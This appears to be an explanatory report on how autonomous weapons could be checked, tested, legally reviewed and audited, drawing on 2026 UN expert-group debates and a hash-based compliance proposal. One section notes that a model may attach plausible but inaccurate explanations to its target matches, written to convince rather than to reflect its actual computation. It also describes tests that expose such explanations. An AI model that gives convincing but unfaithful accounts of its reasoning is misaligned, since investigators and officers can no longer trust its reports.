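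Several delegations have demanded something close to a second check. Some of these demands arose in the argument over which weapons the definition should exclude, so they are not rules for using the weapons it covers. According to the UN transcript of 1 September 2026, South Africa, Canada and Denmark joined other states in wanting the exclusion to mention the circumstances of engagement. Britain's defence ministry, quoted by Kwik and colleagues, maintains that "any system" must verify before an attack that its targets are military.

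| State or group | Related demand or position | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, Panama, Colombia | For the exclusion to apply, people must determine each specific target in a group. | Whether they need evidence from outside the system |
| Brazil, Norway, South Africa, Canada, Denmark | For the exclusion to apply, people must also determine the circumstances of the engagement. | Whether anyone checks the target again before the strike |
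| Singapore, South Korea | For the exclusion to apply, people must take the anticipated circumstances into account. | What happens if the circumstances turn out differently |
| Israel | What matters is who determines the target, not the moment of the strike. | How that person confirms the identification |
| China | A weapon that nobody can stop is one mark of an unacceptable system. | What information would lead someone to stop it |
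| Turkey | A system may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised. | Whether anyone examines the particular target |
| United States | A weapon must stop or seek further input if it can't keep within its operating limits. | How doubtful an identification must be to count |
| United Kingdom | Any system must verify that its targets are military before an attack. | Whether the system that proposes a target may also verify it |
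| NATO members | A target in a city may require data from several sensors or sources. | Whether this applies to targets that a weapon finds after activation |

NATO's doctrine comes closest to calling for a separate source of evidence. Under it, target files also go to analysts who did not assemble them. But the doctrine describes what alliance staff do, and NATO members have not proposed it as a treaty rule for autonomous weapons.

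The December 2025 rolling text contains related safeguards on deactivating weapons and reducing automation bias. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed measures that help users understand how a system functions, which the campaign regards as part of meaningful human control. Understanding a weapon helps users judge when to distrust it, but it does not give them another source of information about the target.

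None of these demands would require a state to use a second sensor, model or source of intelligence separate from the targeting system. A state could meet most of the demands in the table with one camera, one model and an attentive operator. Some governments may have proposed separate checks, but it would be a mistake to count every supporter of human control as a supporter of them.

### Speed

Some attacks leave no time for a second check. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force required Patriot units to get its approval for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this was often impractical against ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot out of the war. Nobody died as a result, but only because no further missiles happened to come. He also warns that operators could be overwhelmed if many missiles arrived at once, and would allow a high level of automation in such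 cases.

However, people and communications cause most of the delay. A second sensor or a database may return an answer in a fraction of a second. Commanders can also do some of the work in advance, for example by setting up the return corridors that the Defense Science Board recommended. Speed can be the wrong priority even in air defence. In the Tornado case, a short wait would probably have saved the aircraft, but the Patriot crew could not know that at the time, and waiting might have killed them if the object had been a missile. A weapon searching for parked lorries can usually look again without that risk.

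### Lost communications and cost

An enemy can jam the link to a person or a second drone, so that the weapon has to rely on the sensors it carries. One of Sari's three options is to programme weapons to disengage when the second check is unavailable. This protects civilians, but it also allows the enemy to defeat the weapons by jamming the link.

An on-board check avoids this problem, though it can be hard to fit. Sari points out that a weapon can process far less information than a deployed headquarters can. A second sensor also adds weight and expense, which matters most for small munitions that an army wants to buy by the thousand. A no-strike list adds much less of both, but somebody has to keep it up to date.

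Trained people are expensive too. Hawley says that after the 1991 Gulf War, the army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews because it trusted the automation. Saving money on the check may therefore contribute to mistaken attacks later. Armies can keep the cost down if they plan for the check early. A notice for a March 2026 briefing by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which UNODA published, describes procurement as the stage at which forces specify how people and machines will interact. Adding another sensor or a separate approval channel to a finished weapon would be harder.

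### Missed targets

Any check that can stop an attack will sometimes stop a lawful one. In the example with independent errors, the second check lets about five more of the 100 launchers escape, and those launchers may kill soldiers or civilians. But the same check removes about 194 other vehicles from the target list, or roughly 41 for each additional launcher missed.

The balance changes if launchers are common. When they make up half of the 10,000 vehicles, the first check alone flags 4,750 launchers and 100 other vehicles. A second independent check reduces the number of other vehicles flagged to 2, but raises the number of missed launchers from 250 to about 488. The army misses more than two additional launchers for every other vehicle that it spares. If those spared vehicles are empty military lorries, the army may reasonably decide that the second check isn't worth having.

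These figures support requiring a separate check in certain settings more than requiring one for every weapon. Where most of the objects a weapon will meet are civilian, a second check that makes different errors from the first is a large improvement. It would help much less on a warship firing at incoming missiles over open sea, where there may be no time for it. In either case, the military has to know how often the two checks make the same mistake, because a second check that shares the first one's errors adds expense and delay without making the people near the target much safer.

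## Tests, legal reviews and records that let others check

To rely on an army's tests of its targeting systems and second checks, legal reviewers, courts and other governments need to know how many trials there were, what they covered and whether the weapon has changed since.

### How many trials a low error rate requires

A recognition system that flags none of 100 civilian vehicles as a rocket launcher in a developers' test may still make mistakes. If its true error rate were 1%, it would make no errors in such a test more than a third of the time, and if the rate were 3%, about 5% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about 3%, but not that it is below 1%.

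Showing with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent trials without an error. If the error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the system makes one error during the trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials.

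Few armies can afford thousands of live firings, and thirty firings without a mistake would show only that the error rate is probably below 10%. So most evidence about target recognition has to come from simulations or from running the software on recorded sensor data, with fewer live firings to check that the whole weapon works.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and represent the conditions of use. Three thousand frames from a video of one tractor are closer to one trial than to 3,000. Trials without buses provide little evidence of how the system will treat them.

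In the expert group, delegations argued about representative test conditions but did not discuss the statistics. According to the UN transcript of 2 September 2026, two observers, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, objected to removing the word "variable" from the passage on test environments. They feared that a state could then test a weapon in a narrow range of settings unlike those in which it would fight. They suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because developers may be able to establish a weapon's performance in other ways.

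Stop Killer Robots doubts that simulations can show how complicated weapons will behave. It told the March session that they give only indications of how simpler, deterministic systems will behave. Simulations leave out whatever their programmers failed to imagine, but developers can also test a complex recognition model on real recordings, as long as the model does not change between the test and the strike. Recordings are less useful for testing a whole mission, because what a weapon sees depends on which way it turns.

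### New surroundings and new software

A good overall result can hide a lack of evidence about particular conditions. Suppose a system completes 3,000 trials without an error, but only 100 of them in fog. The upper limit on its error rate in fog is about 3%, thirty times the limit for the trials as a whole. If the enemy starts covering its lorries with netting, and no trial included netting, the army has no direct evidence about how the system will respond.

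A software update creates a similar problem, since the trials tested the old version. Developers can run the new version on the same recordings overnight to see whether it fails on anything the old version got right. But if they used those recordings to correct the model, a run with no such failures is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned the answers for those particular images without getting better at recognising vehicles.

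A separate testing office could keep recordings that the developers never see. It would need to keep collecting new ones, especially if the army updated its weapons every month to deal with new decoys. Otherwise, developers would gradually learn from their test results which recordings the office was using.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body has to approve the result. The Protocol does not specify who should do the review, but defence ministries usually give it to their lawyers, with advice from engineers and other specialists.

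Legal reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous weapon, they can't answer the last question without test results and a description of how the army plans to use it. The review covers the weapon and its expected uses, but the commander still has to judge each attack.

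Reviewers have no agreed rule on how much unpredictability makes a weapon unlawful. Bruun and colleagues found that states disagreed about whether unpredictability could be a ground for prohibiting a design, because a weapon's unpredictability often depends on where people use it. The researchers recommended that states work through specific scenarios. According to UNODA, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held workshops of this kind during the expert group's final session. Invented scenarios let governments compare their legal reasoning without disclosing a real weapon, but may not test whether reviewers can tell good performance data from bad.

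When a state buys weapons abroad, its reviewers depend on the manufacturer for test results, and the manufacturer may treat the details as commercial secrets. The government has the best chance of getting those details before it signs the contract.

#### Updates, learning and swarms

Delegations disagreed about which changes to a weapon should lead to a new review. The December 2025 text referred to modifications with a "significant" impact, and Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete the word because it allowed permissive interpretations. On 2 September, Britain proposed "material", which it said was more familiar in legal review. According to the UN transcript, the Chair adopted this term in his revised draft the next day because he thought "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

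An army cannot tell from any of these adjectives whether a particular update qualifies. Retraining a model on a few hundred new images can change which vehicles it flags, even if the work looks like routine maintenance. Lowering the confidence threshold changes a single number but may greatly increase false matches. The army has to test the new version to know whether the change is material. It could run a standard set of trials after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if any error rate rose by more than an agreed amount.

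A weapon that keeps learning after activation is harder to review, because by the time it strikes it may differ from the version reviewers approved. Reviewers would have to establish that no change the system could make to itself during a mission would lead to unlawful attacks. For most learning systems, nobody knows how to do that with much confidence.

A swarm can behave in ways that nobody programmed, even if its software never changes. Prestes et al. (2025) compare swarms to simulated ant colonies, in which each ant follows simple rules but the colony builds nests and finds food. They warn that a ban on explicitly programmed behaviour would not cover behaviour that emerges from the group. A legal review of a single drone could also miss it, so lawyers need tests of the swarm at the size the army intends to use, including tests in which some drones lose contact.

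#### Publication and exchange of reviews

Few states publish a detailed account of how they review weapons, and states usually keep the results for particular weapons secret. Membership of the Protocol also doesn't reliably indicate whether a state has effective reviews. Ukraine told the expert group that some states outside the Protocol have effective review procedures, while some parties to it have none.

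Governments have been more willing to discuss their methods. UNODA records that Australia submitted a paper in 2024 on expert meetings it had held about the legal review of autonomous weapons. On 2 September 2026, Britain said the paragraph on legal reviews was valuable particularly because it encouraged states to exchange their practice voluntarily, which could build international confidence in their standards. The December text had encouraged such exchanges, subject to national security and commercial confidentiality.

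States that share how they review weapons can help a government that has never reviewed one with a recognition model. These exchanges can also reveal that a state has no review procedure. But other governments can know which questions a defence ministry asks in its reviews without knowing whether its latest munition mistakes buses for troop carriers.

### What a record of a strike would have to contain

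Suppose an autonomous munition destroys a lorry outside a flour mill. The army believes the lorry was military, and the mill's owner denies it. To reconstruct the strike, an investigator would need several kinds of record:

| Record | What an investigator could establish from it |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, with times and positions | What the weapon was able to detect, and whether it was inside its permitted area |
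| Target profile | Whether ordinary flour lorries also fit the profile |
| Scores for the lorry and for other objects nearby | How strong the match was, and whether the weapon passed over a better one |
| Threshold in force at the time | Whether the weapon followed its settings |
| Exact software version, including the recognition model | Whether this was the version that the army had tested and reviewed |
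| Human instructions, and the information people had when they gave them | Who set the limits, what they knew about the area, and whether anyone tried to stop the attack |

The investigator can use the sensor data and the exact software to run the recognition again and see whether it produces the same score. If the army has kept only the score, nobody can tell whether the camera had a clear view or the lorry was half hidden by smoke. If the army has kept the images but replaced the model, a new run shows what the current version would have done, which may be quite different from what the original did.

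Even a complete log would not show what the lorry was carrying. The investigator would have to examine the wreckage, speak to witnesses and perhaps check the mill's deliveries. The log might show that the weapon worked as its users intended and that the mistake lay in the profile they gave it. The investigation would then move to the people who wrote and approved the profile.

Armies have their own reasons to record what each strike hit. If trials suggested that one strike in 50 would hit the wrong kind of object, but ten of the first 50 do, something in the field differs from the tests. The army can discover this only if it also examines strikes that drew no complaints, because a mistaken strike may leave no survivors to report it.

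#### Traceability in the expert group

Britain was uneasy about the word "traceable" in the expert group's text. It told the group that, in technical use, the word generally refers to reconstructing an AI system's life cycle, the origins of its data and the logic behind its outputs. In that sense, it does not mean tracing an attack to an accountable decision-maker. Britain considered traceability closely related to explainability and suggested that the text refer only to explainability.

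It is useful to distinguish between recording what a system does and understanding how it works. An army can keep a perfect log of a system whose reasoning nobody understands, or field a simple, easily explained system that records nothing. An investigator looking into the strike at the mill would learn more from the log.

Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed the most practical wording. They pointed out that the paragraphs on testing, training and anticipated effects already covered much of what delegations meant by predictability, reliability and explainability, but that the text covered traceability least. They suggested that states keep records, "such as operational logs", sufficient to reconstruct and review how the weapon functioned. This sentence would have gone into the paragraph on investigations, so that it could stay in the text even if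 delegations failed to agree on the disputed clause.

The Chair's account of his revised draft on 3 September does not mention such a duty. The December text had none either, although it called for effective internal mechanisms to investigate incidents. One state might decide it needed logs to investigate effectively, but another could rely on interviews and mission reports.

### Why a model's own explanation may be wrong

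Some developers may offer an explanation in place of a detailed log. A system might attach the note "Military lorry, identified by its covered load and heavy axles" to the match at the mill. An officer can read this much faster than a table of numbers, and it may be true. But a language model can write a plausible sentence about an image without access to how a separate recognition model calculated the score. Even when one model produces both the score and the sentence, it may have learned to write reasons that people find convincing.

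Investigators can test the explanation by changing the image. If they digitally remove the covered load and heavy axles and the score stays at 0.93, these features probably did not determine the result. If they then remove the muddy track behind the lorry and the score falls to 0.4, the model may have associated mud with military vehicles. These tests need care because editing can make an image look unnatural, which can lower the score by itself. They also require the original sensor data and the exact software version, so investigators still need the log even when they have an explanation.

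Australia told the expert group that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. That is sensible for the officer using the weapon, who needs to know when it is likely to fail. An investigator needs more, because the officer may have misunderstood the system.

### A proposal for records that a state cannot secretly change

An army that investigates its own strike could alter the log before showing it to anyone else. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposed a way to prevent this. The two physicists wrote it for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. They assumed a treaty that banned such weapons, with narrow exceptions for missile defence, but allowed remotely controlled and semi-autonomous ones.

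They warned that making a semi-autonomous weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as throwing a software switch, and that a remotely controlled vehicle with sophisticated sensors might need only new software. Because they considered it virtually impossible to prove that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, they wanted states to be able to prove after an attack that a person had ordered it.

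The scheme relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and the hash does not reveal what the file contains. The proposal works as follows:

1. The operator's console records what is on the screen, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
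2. The state keeps the part of this record that runs up to and includes the commands to select and attack the target.
3. A "glass box" on the console stores a hash of the record and the time of the attack command. Its hardware and software are open, so that all parties to the treaty know what it does.
4. The box sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. The second box records when the weapon fires and stores a hash of the weapon's own data.
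5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically. They download the hashes and times, and check that the boxes work and that nobody has tampered with them.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the state for its record. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the attack, and the times should show that the command came before the shot.

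The state would not have to hand over any video unless somebody questioned a strike, and even then it could reveal only selected details. Revealing only part of a record needs more work, because if the state blacks out a map in the corner of the screen, the hash of the edited file no longer matches the original. The console would have to calculate separate hashes for different parts of the record, so that inspectors could check some parts without seeing the rest.

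#### Staged records

A hash proves that a record has not changed, but not that it was true to begin with. A government could feed a staged video to the console, or have an operator press the button every time the computer highlighted a vehicle. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claim only that their system would make the evidence hard to forge.

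They do set a demanding standard for the person's decision. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and must otherwise hold fire. The record could help outsiders apply this standard, because it would show what was on the screen and how many seconds passed before the command. For example, an operator who approved forty targets in two minutes would have trouble claiming to have examined them.

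#### Lost weapons

A munition that dives into its target usually destroys any recorder on board, and the enemy may shoot down or capture a drone that was supposed to return. The console's record would survive, so the state could still show that somebody had ordered an attack, but not that the weapon had hit the target it was ordered to hit. Inspectors also could not easily distinguish a recorder lost in combat from one that a government was withholding.

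Sending more data to the console during the flight would help until the enemy jammed the link, which is also when a government would be most tempted to let the weapon choose its own target.

#### Software that changes easily

If a weapon switched to an autonomous mode and fired, its recording box would show a shot without a matching command from the console. Inspectors would discover this only if the box survived, and they would learn nothing about weapons that the state had never registered.

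Gubrud and Altmann thought that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which a state would struggle to hide. Their argument is more convincing for a new kind of aircraft than for a new recognition model. Developers can do much of the work on a model by running recordings through a computer in an ordinary office. The treaty's exception for missile defence would also let them openly test some of the same software.

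#### Military secrecy

Under the scheme, inspectors would not need a weapon's source code or training data. Turkey said the expert group's report should not be read as requiring anyone to share these. Gubrud and Altmann say a leak from the organisation's database would reveal only "strings of gibberish", but the database would also contain the time of every attack command, so an enemy could learn from it when a force was most active and how often it fired.

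States would also have to register every remotely operated weapon and let inspectors visit. This may be tolerable for a few hundred large drones, but the cost of the boxes and the number of visits could be prohibitive for an army that uses thousands of cheap ones a month.

#### Using the method without a ban

The elements of September 2026 do not ban weapons that choose their own targets, so proof that a person ordered each attack would be irrelevant to many of them. But the same method could protect other records. Before launching a munition, an army could calculate a hash of the munition's instructions, including the area, time limit, target profile, threshold and software version, and deposit the hash with an outside body. If the munition later hit the lorry at the mill, the army could reveal the instructions and prove that it had not written stricter ones afterwards. Investigators would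 still have to decide whether the instructions had been reasonable.

### Would any government accept outside inspection?

At the expert group's final session, no government appears to have proposed outside inspection of autonomous weapons. Even the observers' suggestion about logs would have left the records with the state that used the weapon.

A few delegations wanted investigations to be less of an internal matter. Ukraine argued that customary law requires states to suppress violations and have effective means of investigating them, and that this duty "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state". Peru was willing to delete the word "internal" and refer to effective mechanisms. Neither asked for foreign inspectors. On 3 September, the Chair instead shortened the paragraph to avoid "dictating or interfering in internal matters".

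Brazil has suggested a more modest way to build confidence. In 2024 and 2025, it submitted papers on possible uses of a technical standard, IEEE 7007-2021, according to the document lists of UNODA and Reaching Critical Will. The standard, from a professional body called the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is a set of ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that define concepts and their relations so that both people and computers can use them. *Standardizing an Ontology for Ethically Aligned Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Houghtaling, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first industry standard to provide ontologies for robot ethics and related subjects such as transparency, responsibility and accountability.

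Brazil presents the standard as a building block for confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that reassure other states and do not necessarily involve inspections. A shared vocabulary could help with logs and legal reviews. If one army's records use "operator" for the person who launches a weapon and another's for the person who monitors its flight, investigators may misunderstand who was responsible. UNIDIR's *Towards Ethically Driven Robotics and Automation Systems* (2022), a webinar notice, also suggested that such standards could inform the expert group's discussions of responsibility and accountability. But a vocabulary does not show whether log entries are true, and a government can adopt one without showing anyone its records.

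States could agree on a treaty without solving these problems. Gubrud and Altmann point out that governments regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which have no compliance measures. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions require states to report on the banned weapons they are eliminating, and a monitor run by non-governmental organisations tracks their compliance. A similar group could investigate strikes by autonomous weapons by interviewing witnesses and examining wreckage, but it would usually need the attacker's records to find out whether a person or a program had chosen the target.
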